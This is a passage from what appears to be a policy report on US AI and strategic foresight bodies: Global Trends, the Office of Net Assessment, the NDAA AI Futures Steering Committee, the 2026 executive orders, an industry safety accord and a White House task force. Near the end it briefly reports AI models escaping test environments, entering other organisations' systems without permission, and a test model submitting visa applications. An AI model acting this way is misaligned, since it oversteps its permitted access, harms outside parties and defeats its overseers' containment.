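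Gabbard cancelled the 2025 edition and eliminated the team (Straight Arrow News, *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*). Former officials told the *New York Times* that the report's warnings about climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that *Global Trends* had ever served a political agenda and warned that without the report the country might be less prepared for threats such as climate change.

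Saving money does not seem to have been the main reason for closing the group. ODNI estimated the savings from changes to four other units, ranging from $7 million to $40 million a year, but gave no figure for this one. The charge of neglect also seems doubtful, since the group's main job was to produce *Global Trends* every four years and it had a new edition in draft.

#### Partisanship and tradecraft

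The charge about professional standards is more serious. American intelligence analysts must follow nine "tradecraft" standards, which the government introduced after the agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Among other things, analysts must describe how reliable their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternatives. The draft could have broken any of these standards, for example by treating one climate projection as a certainty.

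But contradicting a president's priorities does not break the rules. The same directive requires analysis to be independent of political considerations, so analysts would have violated it if they had softened a warning because it conflicted with the president's energy policy.

ODNI did not quote the draft or identify which standards the draft had breached, so outsiders cannot check the finding. Gabbard could have published the draft, with any secret material removed, alongside her staff's objections so that readers could judge both.

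Earlier editions partly support her suspicion, because choosing scenarios involves political judgement. In the most hopeful scenario from 2021, the United States and its allies lead a revival of democracy. In another, a global food crisis leads the European Union and China to organise a worldwide campaign against climate change and poverty. A reader sceptical of alliances or climate policy could reasonably feel that the writers had chosen futures in which those things succeed.

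But the council also discussed climate change in its 2008 edition, when George W. Bush was president, so the subject was established in the series long before Biden took office. The council also did much of the work on the 2021 edition during Trump's first term. The public evidence that the series was partisan is weak, although the unpublished draft may have had problems that this evidence doesn't show.

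Gabbard had dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy in May 2025, a few weeks after the council contradicted the White House by judging that Venezuela's government was probably not directing a criminal gang. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. Whatever her motive, analysts who saw the dismissals and then the closure had good reason to think they could lose their jobs over an unwelcome judgement.

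#### What Global Trends got right and wrong

Several of the series' warnings look impressive now. In 2000, nine months before the September 11 attacks, the council expected terrorists to become more sophisticated and to aim for mass casualties. In 2004 it imagined a new Islamic caliphate, ten years before Islamic State declared one. In 2008 it warned of a dangerous new respiratory disease and named coronaviruses like SARS among the possible causes. A 2017 scenario included a pandemic in 2023 that cut global travel and trade, and Covid-19 arrived in 2020.

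These successes are weaker evidence of foresight than they seem. A report that describes dozens of dangers over 20 years will probably be right about some of them, and the council rarely gave probabilities that anyone could score. The pandemic scenario was not a forecast, though it could have helped officials who used it to check hospital supplies or plan for border closures. The pandemic still caught many governments unprepared, including the American one.

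The council also made clear mistakes. In 2008 it expected that oil producers outside the OPEC cartel would be unable to keep up with growing demand. American oil production more than doubled over the next decade, mainly because companies learned to extract oil from shale.

For its 2012 edition, the council asked outside academics to review the four earlier editions. They found that the council had usually been right about the direction of change but had tended to underestimate its speed. For example, China's power had consistently grown faster than expected. This problem is also familiar in AI forecasting. A government that correctly expects AI to transform office work, but thinks it will happen ten years later than it does, will start preparing too late.

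The council did discuss advanced AI. Its 2017 edition included fears that automation might displace workers faster than economies could adapt. In 2021 it mentioned AGI as a possibility and expected AI to improve almost every aspect of life by 2040. It also listed "runaway AI" as a threat to human survival alongside nuclear war and engineered pandemics. But none of its five scenarios for 2040 was mainly about very advanced AI, so officials who worked only from the scenarios would have had little reason to prepare for it.

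That edition came out about a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2025 report would have been the series' first chance to cover the AI developments since then. ODNI has not disclosed what the draft said about AI, so it is impossible to know whether it contained a useful warning or only another brief mention.

Restarting the series would take time. Straight Arrow News explains that intelligence staff work on an edition for months under one administration so they can release it early in the next. A new team would need to start under the current administration, which abolished the old team, to have an edition ready for the president who takes office in January 2029.

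The director's office has become less stable since then. In June 2026 the acting director, Bill Pulte, removed about 50 more staff in less than a week, according to *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Defense One reports that the Senate has since confirmed Jay Clayton as director, whose job now includes leading an AI task force. Clayton could restore a small futures team without new legislation, but a later director could abolish it just as easily.

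### The Office of Net Assessment

RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, defines a net assessment as a comparison of the United States with its adversaries. This involves more than counting weapons. For example, an analyst comparing American and Chinese military AI might start with each side's chips and models, then ask which side's commanders would trust AI with important decisions, how easily each side could disrupt the other's networks, and how these differences might change over 20 years.

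Andrew Marshall, who had worked at RAND, ran the office from 1973 to 2015 under eight presidents. He sent its findings directly to the Pentagon's leaders so that other officials could not block or weaken them. Jim Baker, a retired Air Force officer, then ran the office for almost ten years.

On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo that abolished the Office of Net Assessment, moved its staff to other jobs and ended its research contracts. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* reported that day that he also gave his deputy 30 days to plan how to rebuild the office in line with the defense secretary's priorities. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the decision would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges" and that the department would continue long-term assessments.

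The office's place in law gave it little protection. The U.S. House of Representatives (2014) included a section on it in a defence bill, a few months after an earlier defence secretary had moved to put the office under the Pentagon's policy chief. Hegseth still abolished it with only a memo. Closing the Office of Technology Assessment, by contrast, took most of a year and votes in both houses of Congress, which gave its supporters time to make their case, and they nearly won.

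#### Why its low cost did not save it

The office cost $10 million to $20 million a year out of a Pentagon budget of about $850 billion, according to a *New York Times* report carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025). Even at the higher figure, the office would have paid for itself if its advice had made the rest of the department's spending 0.003% more effective.

A small budget can make an office easier to close. A fighter aircraft programme employs people in many congressional districts, and their representatives fight to keep it. An office with a dozen staff and some research contracts has few such defenders, and this one's most determined critic in Congress had been pursuing it for years.

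That critic was the Republican senator Chuck Grassley, who thought the office wasted money and neglected its main job. Grassley recalls in a letter that in 2020 he proposed cutting its budget to $10 million a year. He wrote to Hegseth again in February 2025, asking which net assessments the office had produced since 2007 and what contracts it had signed in the previous ten years. The Independent reports that when Hegseth closed the office, Grassley called it "wasteful and ineffective" and said the closure would save over $20 million a year.

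Some of his complaints were well founded. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the office had not kept enough records to show that one academic had done all his contracted work properly. Fox News reports that the office had failed to produce classified net assessments for years and that one of its analysts, Adam Lovinger, had complained to the director. If so, the office had stopped producing the assessments that justified its name and its direct access to the secretary.

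Grassley also objected to some of the research, citing a workshop report on Americans as a warlike people and a study that claimed to find signs of autism in Vladimir Putin. The study relied largely on how Putin moved in videos, which is a poor basis for a diagnosis. An office that funds unusual ideas will inevitably fund some bad ones, so a few weak studies do not prove that the office was useless, though this does not excuse missing contract records.

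Instead of closing the office, Congress or the secretary could have dealt with these problems by requiring one secret net assessment a year, publishing a list of all contracts, and having outside experts review a sample of the work. If the office had still not done its job, the case for closing it would have been much stronger.

The day after Hegseth's memo, the Pentagon also accused the office in a post on X of taking part in what it called the "Russian collusion hoax". The academic whose records were incomplete had, according to news reports, been an FBI informant during the investigation of Trump's 2016 campaign. The missing records are evidence of poor management, but they do not show that the office took part in the investigation. RSIS concluded from the accusation that politics was at least part of the motive for the closure. *Eliminating the Pentagon’s think tank is a senseless mistake*,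 an opinion article in The Hill, called the decision a "vendetta-driven act of self-harm". Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, thought the closure would make the country less able to prepare for future conflicts.

#### The record of its assessments

Andrew Krepinevich, who used to work in the office, defends its record in CNAS's *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025). In the 1990s, when most people in Washington expected China to become a cooperative trading partner, the office's analysts concluded that China wanted the ability to overturn the American-led international order. Krepinevich credits them with being right decades early. He is not a neutral judge, but China's later military growth supports his view.

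Marshall had also been right about Soviet military spending. In the 1970s he argued that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was underestimating its share of the Soviet economy. In 1976 the agency roughly doubled its estimate, to 11–13% of national output, and later evidence suggests that the true figure was higher still. A strained economy was one reason the Soviet Union eventually collapsed.

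In 1988 a working group that Marshall chaired with the economist Charles Wolf expected China to have one of the world's three largest economies by 2010, and it had the second largest that year. But the group's projections for 2010 also included the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991. It is easier to recognise that a rival is in decline than to predict how its government will fall, and the American government needed to prepare for both.

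The office's work also shows how easily the public can mistake a scenario for a prediction. In 2003 it commissioned a study of sudden climate change from Peter Schwartz, a former head of scenario planning at Shell, and Doug Randall. They imagined storms making The Hague uninhabitable by 2007 and north-western Europe's climate becoming more like Siberia's by 2020. Neither happened. They had described the scenario as extreme and unlikely, but newspapers presented it as a secret Pentagon forecast. If officials fear this kind of coverage, they will avoid commissioning studies of extreme dangers, including those from AI.

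The office's most important work, its formal net assessments, is secret, so outsiders cannot measure how often the assessments were right or learn what they concluded about AI. Secrecy allowed analysts to use intelligence and write frankly about allies. It also meant that when the office came under attack, its defenders could offer the public anecdotes but no complete record.

#### The value of unwelcome advice

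Krepinevich recalls Marshall describing the office's role as "to inform, not to please". A hypothetical example shows why that is useful. Suppose a secretary gives a new AI weapons plan a 70% chance of success. An independent office endorses 80% of plans that would succeed and 30% of those that would fail. If it endorses this plan, the secretary should raise the probability of success to (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3), or about 86%. If it objects, the secretary should lower the probability to 40% and probably reconsider the plan.

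An office that endorses every plan would leave the probability at 70% and so tell the secretary nothing. The independent office is useful because it sometimes objects, in this example to about 35% of the plans. Some of those objections would be wrong, and all would be embarrassing if they leaked, so a secretary could easily come to see such an office as an opponent.

The office's influence therefore varied from one defence secretary to the next, and its work sometimes led to no tangible result, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports. When Carter, the physicist who had criticised Reagan's missile shield, became defence secretary in 2015, he wanted more work on near-term threats alongside the long-term studies, according to Breaking Defense. Some near-term work can keep a busy client interested, but too much would turn a foresight office into another source of daily briefings.

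#### Whether the office still exists

Accounts of the office's current status seem to conflict. The *Washington Post* reported in October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it, and it appears to have a smaller budget. But a Department of Defense (2026) list of senior posts, current to July 2026, places net assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions". The entry records that Hegseth abolished the office and the director's position on 13 March 2025. It lists no director after Baker and mentions no restoration. An August edition keeps net assessment under the same heading.

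Both accounts can be true. The list covers senior officials and is not presented as complete, so it might omit the head of a less important office. The same chapter includes the Pentagon's assistant for privacy and civil liberties, a post that Hegseth demoted in October 2025, so a position can appear there even if some version of it survives.

Hegseth most likely abolished the original office, together with its director's post as a principal adviser to the secretary, and later created a smaller office with the same name. The new office may still do useful work, but if it has to report through officials whose programmes it might criticise, it will lack the protection that Marshall considered essential. It also shares the subject of future warfare with a newer Pentagon committee on advanced AI. Unlike the original office, that committee exists under a written order from Congress.

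## The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025) required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The section is part of the annual defence policy act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The committee's main job is to make policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or achieve AGI.

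Congress passes a defence policy act every year, so members attach many smaller proposals to it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in this one, many of them meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI.

### From Rounds's bill to the law

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced the original proposal on 31 July 2025 as *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The final law kept the co-chairs, named members, reporting date and expiry date, but changed much of the rest.

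| | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Responsibilities | Five | Six |
| Study of the technology | Its current trajectory | Its forecast trajectory over several time horizons |
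| Strategy | Adopting AGI, with ethical and policy guardrails | "Risk-informed" adoption, governance and oversight, with technical guardrails as well |
| Money | New funding methods, such as loans and purchase commitments | Broad needs for funding, staff and infrastructure |
| Meetings | No rule | At least once every three months |

The two texts do not show who made these changes or why. The changes turned a study of AGI into something closer to strategic foresight, since the committee now has to look at several time horizons instead of only the current trajectory. The law is also stronger on safety. Rounds's bill called for guardrails and a study of threats from adversaries, but it did not use the word "risk".

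The most significant thing dropped from the compromise text was the definition of AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, which covered that text in December 2025, used a definition from IBM, in which AGI can match or exceed people at any task. A system that outperformed people at 80% of cognitive tasks would be AGI under Rounds's definition but not under IBM's.

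Leaving the term undefined did little to narrow the committee's work, because its policy has to cover any system more advanced than existing ones. But what counts as "existing" changes with every new model. Officials could draft rules in the summer for a system nobody had built and find it on sale before they reported in January. They could avoid this by tying the rules to abilities, such as completing a month-long cyber operation without help, but the law does not require them to.

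### Members and responsibilities

The committee's co-chairs are the deputy defense secretary, who is the Pentagon's second most senior civilian, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior military officer. Section 1535 lists 11 other members: the deputy heads of five armed services and of the National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence, the chief financial officer, and the chief digital and AI officer. The defense secretary can add others.

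The under secretary for policy is not on the list, which is surprising for a committee that has to write policy, especially since the policy staff lead the revision of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. The secretary could fill the gap by appointing a representative.

The committee has six responsibilities:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any existing system, and for reducing its risks.
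2. Analyse where the technology is heading, including AI agents, new chips and other developments that could lead to AGI.
3. Assess how adversaries may use AI, including whether they are pursuing AGI.
4. Work out how putting advanced AI into military networks would affect future commanders.
5. Develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, with guardrails, ways for people to override it, an estimate of the resources needed and measurable goals.
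6. Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop defences.

The second responsibility calls for forecasts, but the law does not require scenarios, exercises, or probabilities that could later be scored. The committee could therefore comply by describing trends in general terms, which would give a commander little help in deciding what to prepare for.

The fourth and fifth responsibilities already matter. In *Written Statement for the Record*, submitted to a House subcommittee, Stanley (2026), the chief digital and AI officer, credited two AI and data systems with helping American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in a few weeks of operations against Iran. Suppose a new rule required an officer to spend ten minutes checking each target. The checks would take about 2,170 hours, or 36 hours each for 60 officers. That workload is manageable, but some targets would move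 before the check was complete. The committee would have to decide when the delay was worth it, and whether ten minutes was long enough for an officer to find a mistake made by a system more capable than the officer.

### Little time and no budget

The deputy secretary must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and a sunset clause ends the committee on 31 December 2027 unless it is renewed. If the Pentagon set up the committee on the last permitted day, it would have ten months before the report was due and 21 months before the committee expired. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that the committee might meet only three or four times before it reports. If each meeting lasted two hours, the members would have spent six to eight hours together on all six responsibilities.

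The committee's members may be able to do little between meetings. Section 1535 provides no dedicated staff or money, so anyone who works for the committee has to come from another office. Basumallik and colleagues expect busy members to be tempted to send subordinates, who may have less authority and may write a report that satisfies Congress while putting off the hardest disagreements.

The committee's members have full schedules. Emil Michael, for example, is both the research under secretary and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and he told senators in May that he had taken charge of six innovation bodies, including Stanley's office. In October President Trump made him one of four leaders of a White House AI task force, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). His knowledge of the field should help the committee, but he has many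 other duties that are more urgent.

Congress gave more time to two other bodies it created in the same act, both of which deal mainly with AI the Pentagon can already use.

| | Model assessment team | Task force on AI test environments | AI Futures Steering Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline to set it up | 1 June 2026 | 1 April 2026 | 1 April 2026 |
| First required account to Congress | Briefing within 30 days of being set up | Briefing by 1 August 2026 | Report by 31 January 2027 |
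| End date | 31 December 2030 | 1 January 2030 | 31 December 2027 |

Of the bodies discussed here, the committee looks furthest ahead but has the shortest lifespan. One argument for the early end date is that it forces Congress to decide whether the committee is useful before it becomes permanent. Basumallik and colleagues recommend a similar sunset of one to two years for detailed rules on autonomous weapons, so that Congress can correct them quickly.

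But a short-lived committee is better suited to a subject that changes slowly. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every three months, as it did in the measurements that the Government Office for Science cites, it would grow about 13-fold in the 11 months between the report and the committee's end. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a superhuman AI researcher during that period. The law requires the committee to keep meeting, but the committee does not have to publish an update.

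The defense secretary could keep the committee going after 2027 without a new law, because its members already work for the department. Any policy the Pentagon had issued on the committee's advice could also stay in force.

### What is publicly known about its work

Basumallik and colleagues found no public information as of 30 June 2026 on whether the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or whether it had met, and no later announcement has come to light. This is weak evidence that nothing happened, because the law does not require the Pentagon to announce the committee's creation or its meetings, and senior officials have good reason to discuss rivals' AI programmes in secret. If the Pentagon met the April deadline and has followed the law since, the committee will have met at least twice by October.

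Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 3 March to ask for a staff briefing within 60 days, by 2 May, on the plans for the committee (*Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Neither his office nor the Pentagon appears to have said publicly whether the briefing took place.

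Two of the committee's named members gave evidence to Congress later that month. Stanley's statement of 14 May was about getting AI to more of the armed forces faster, and did not mention the committee or AGI. Michael appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 19 May. In the transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026), neither he nor any senator mentioned the committee. The omission is understandable because both hearings were about current programmes and budgets, but Congress had ordered the committee's work five months earlier and missed an opportunity to ask about it.

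The senators did ask about another body that Congress had created, the Biotechnology Management Office. Senator Joni Ernst warned that a mandate without leadership "really is just an organizational chart entry". Michael replied that the office had a leader who reported to the deputy secretary, and a draft charter that he believed her staff had seen. The Pentagon could give the same kind of information about the AI committee without revealing anything secret.

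Officials think about future AI outside the committee too. At a hearing, Michael predicted that several companies would have models capable of serving as cyber weapons by the end of 2026, and that biological and chemical risks would be the worry in 2027. He also thought the rules on autonomous weapons would need to change more often than in the past. These judgements are useful, but they cannot replace a plan for what the armed forces should do if he is right.

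### Adoption, rivalry and risk together

Section 1535 gives the same people three jobs that can conflict: getting advanced AI into use, keeping up with adversaries, and preventing harm. Combining these jobs has advantages, because the people who would have to pay for a safeguard and work with it also help design it. A separate safety committee could recommend limits without having to consider what China was doing, and the officials who buy AI could then ignore its advice.

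The danger is that adoption and rivalry will take up most of the members' attention. Their other work already pushes them that way. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, describes the shift to military AI as "a race" in its January strategy, which applies to all of them. They also have numbers to show for adoption. Michael told the Senate that 1.4 million people in the department had used its generative AI tools, up from 80,000, but there is no equally simple count of accidents that guardrails have prevented.

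Ernst put the Pentagon's request for its autonomous warfare group at about $55 billion for 2027, up from $225 million. The committee has no money of its own, so if it found a serious problem, it would have to persuade the officials in charge of such a programme, some of whom are committee members, to slow down.

In his letter, Banks suggested six subjects for the committee, all framed around China. One was whether AI could become good enough at AI research to improve itself rapidly. He asked whether this would give one country a lasting lead, but not whether either country could keep control of such a system. Some of his other suggestions would also help with safety. For example, ways of detecting secret data centres could be used to check an agreement between rivals as well as to watch for a Chinese breakthrough.

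The committee could reduce the conflict by giving one senior member the job of arguing for caution and by recording in its report where members disagreed. The law allows both steps but does not require them.

### What the legal mandate adds

The committee's legal basis gives it some advantages over the Office of Net Assessment, which a defense secretary abolished with a memo. Congress has set a date for the committee's report and required it to be unclassified, apart from an optional classified annex. The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part, so outside experts will be able to criticise the committee's reasoning, which they could rarely do with the office's assessments.

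The members' rank may be even more valuable. The committee includes the chief financial officer and the officials who buy the Pentagon's weapons, so if they became convinced that very capable AI might arrive in 2027, they could change spending plans themselves. But this only works if they take part. If their assistants wrote the report, the Pentagon would still face the usual problem of getting senior people to act on someone else's findings.

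Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon has used similar committees to get work moving on software and autonomous systems. They also warn that such bodies sometimes do more to reassure Congress than to change anything. Both outcomes are possible here because the law requires only a meeting every three months and one report. Section 1535 does not withhold part of a budget until the report arrives, as Congress sometimes does. The department could also put its most important conclusions in the secret annex and publish only generalities.

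The January report should make it easier to tell which outcome is more likely. A serious report would define the AI abilities that concern the committee, estimate when AI might have them, and specify which officials would act and how much money they would need. If the report mostly lists existing programmes, the committee has probably not done much new thinking. Congress would then have 11 months to press for more before the committee expires.

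### The proposed AGI Preparedness Initiative

In June 2026, Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, proposed something much closer to a permanent foresight unit. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have amended the next defence policy bill to create an AGI Preparedness Initiative under the chief digital and AI officer.

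The amendment defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of domains, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and self-improvement. It would also have required the Pentagon to describe several tiers of AGI, so that officials could connect each tier to particular decisions. A single threshold could miss an AI system that becomes dangerous in cyberattacks long before it can do most other work.

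Harrigan's proposal was also more specific about methods. Staff would run war games and tabletop exercises on AI crises, then write response plans, including how the Pentagon would work with AI companies and the owners of large computing clusters. They would look for gaps in the department's legal powers and feed what they learned into military contingency plans within a year. For example, an exercise might begin with a foreign government stealing an American model and reveal that nobody in the Pentagon had authority to order a data centre to disconnect. Section 1535 allows the committee to run the same exercise but does not require it.

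At least half of the technical staff would need a graduate education or equivalent experience in AI or a related field, and staff could spend 90 days or more working at leading AI laboratories. That would help the Pentagon judge companies' claims, though it could also make staff more sympathetic to the companies. The initiative would have to set measurable targets, report every year and explain any targets it missed. The amendment set no end date but also specified no funding.

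It shared the committee's mixture of aims. It would set up a team to monitor China's progress and a study of whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself in a secure, centralised project. A preparedness office that recommended such a project might find it harder to give impartial warnings about it. Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat from the same state, proposed a separate amendment to the same bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Her amendment focused on risk, calling for a review of catastrophic and other significant risks from the Pentagon's own use of advanced AI.

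Harrigan submitted his amendment to the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments members can debate. The public record does not clearly show whether the House voted on it. The House passed its bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the House version of the same date, does not list an AGI initiative in its contents for the part of the bill where Harrigan wanted to put it. Nor does it list Foushee's review in the part she had chosen.

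Neither absence proves that negotiators rejected the idea completely, because they can move a proposal to another part of a bill, and the 2026 act put its AI committee among the cyber provisions. The bill was also not final. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had released separate versions. Unless the final act extends section 1535 or creates a successor, the Pentagon's legal duty to plan for AGI through this committee will end on 31 December 2027.

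## The White House's 2026 AI orders and its 120-day task force

Congress set the timetable for the Pentagon's committee, but most other American policy on advanced AI in 2026 came from President Trump, who could change it within days. In May he pulled an order on AI security, and in June he signed a slightly weaker one. In the autumn he got safety commitments from six companies and created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to work out how the government should handle the technology. The task force's 120 days end in February 2027.

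### The order pulled in May and signed in June

The White House abruptly postponed the first order in late May, after it had already invited top AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump said the draft could have hindered the American lead over China. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes as nearly identical to a draft that *Politico* had published on 22 May.

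The best-known change shortened the time the government can examine a new model before other organisations get it. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and the signed order allows up to 30. It is unclear whether the version Trump pulled, which he considered a threat to American leadership, still had the longer period. If it did, removing 60 days of voluntary access was much of what changed before he signed.

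Industry representatives had argued that 90 days would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every three months, as in the measurements the Government Office for Science cites, then by the time a model held back for 90 days was released, the newest models could handle tasks twice as long. After a 30-day delay, they could handle tasks about 26% longer. But a fixed review period would not slow the rate of progress, because each model would come out up to three months later and the next would still follow at the usual interval. Developers could also shorten the delay by submitting a model for review while they were still finishing it.

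The shorter period matters more to the testers. Thirty days include about 21 working days, and 90 include about 64. A team that needed eight weeks to find out whether a model could break into a power company's network would have had time under the earlier drafts, but not under the signed order.

The signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes how the reviews should work. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop secret tests of AI models' abilities in cyber operations and set a threshold. A developer can ask whether a model it is building crosses that threshold. If the NSA's director decides that it does, the model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies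 that run critical infrastructure. Agencies may therefore have longer than 30 days before the public gets the model. The developer can decline at any stage, and the order does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the scheme could miss a dangerous model if major developers don't take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days is too short. The order also provides no new money. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can coordinate the search for software flaws, but the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for one.

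Eight of the order's nine main tasks had deadlines of 30 or 60 days. They would help protect hospitals, banks and government networks from attacks that were already possible or soon would be. None required an agency to estimate what AI might be able to do in a year. The secret tests come closest to foresight, because agencies have to maintain them and a series of results could reveal a trend.

Three days later, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 to speed up AI adoption. It orders the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The Congressional Research Service notes that it also requires the systems they adopt to be reliable, steerable and controllable, and directs several agencies to help companies secure their data centres. The agencies that must check whether a model is controllable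 must therefore also spread its use quickly.

### The September order and accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order directing federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the name had beaten "superior intelligence" in a poll on Trump's social media account, with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The legal definition of AI did not change immediately, but Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days (until 28 November) to draft a new one for Congress.

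The change of name complicates planning for more capable AI. Forecasters already use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but federal documents now use almost the same word for any AI, potentially including spam filters. Officials who want a rule to cover only the far more capable systems will have to describe what those systems can do.

The same day, Trump published a two-page accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that companies should have. First, they monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, during both training and use. An internal team then checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it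 again. Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure problems get fixed.

| | June order | September accord |
|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that act in unintended ways |
| When checks happen | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Throughout training and use |
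| Who does the checking | Government agencies, if the developer agrees | The company and an outside auditor |
| Who acts on problems | Not specified | The company, overseen by a committee of its board |
| New legal duties for companies | None | None |

The accord is more ambitious than the order in one respect. A company that finds a dangerous tendency during training can still change the model fairly easily, whereas a government tester who finds it three weeks before release will face pressure to let the launch go ahead. But the accord leaves enforcement to the companies. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. According to the text, though, it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

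### Why the White House changed course

The administration does not seem to have given a clear reason for the change, but the accord's contents suggest that a series of accidents contributed to it. The accord asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. The June order had no comparable provision, and its section on crime is about people who use AI to break into computers. Mascellino links the accord's wording to disclosures by three of the companies that signed it. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the environments meant to contain them.

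Politics probably affected the timing. *Politico*, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), described the new name as an attempt to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein in its development. In AP-NORC interviews that ended the day before the signing, most American adults said AI was developing too fast. The midterm elections were five weeks away. An accord gave the president something to announce without a fight in Congress or new legal duties for the companies.

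Electoral politics alone does not explain the agreement's terms, since a vaguer promise would have made an equally good announcement and few voters were asking for independent board committees. The most plausible explanation is that the incidents shaped what the companies agreed to, while public opinion and the election made the White House want an agreement by the end of September.

### The Super Intelligence Force

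Trump announced the task force on 4 October, the week after meeting leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other three leaders are Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson, former venture capitalist Scott Kupor and Emil Michael from the Pentagon. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

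Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started the 120-day period. The period ends on 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The report will cover cyberattacks and the protection of essential services, biological dangers and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability".

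The third subject could include the loss-of-control scenarios that Britain keeps in its AI risk register. Mass unemployment is not among the three subjects, although it dominates two of the British government's five scenarios for 2030.

Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the leaders divided some of the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run a working group on the accord, and Michael will build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting.

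Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He knows this model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises one for stockbrokers, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That body writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them. Expulsion is a serious threat because federal law requires most brokers to belong. An AI company could leave a voluntary body as soon as a rule became expensive, so an equally strong version for AI would probably need an act of Congress.

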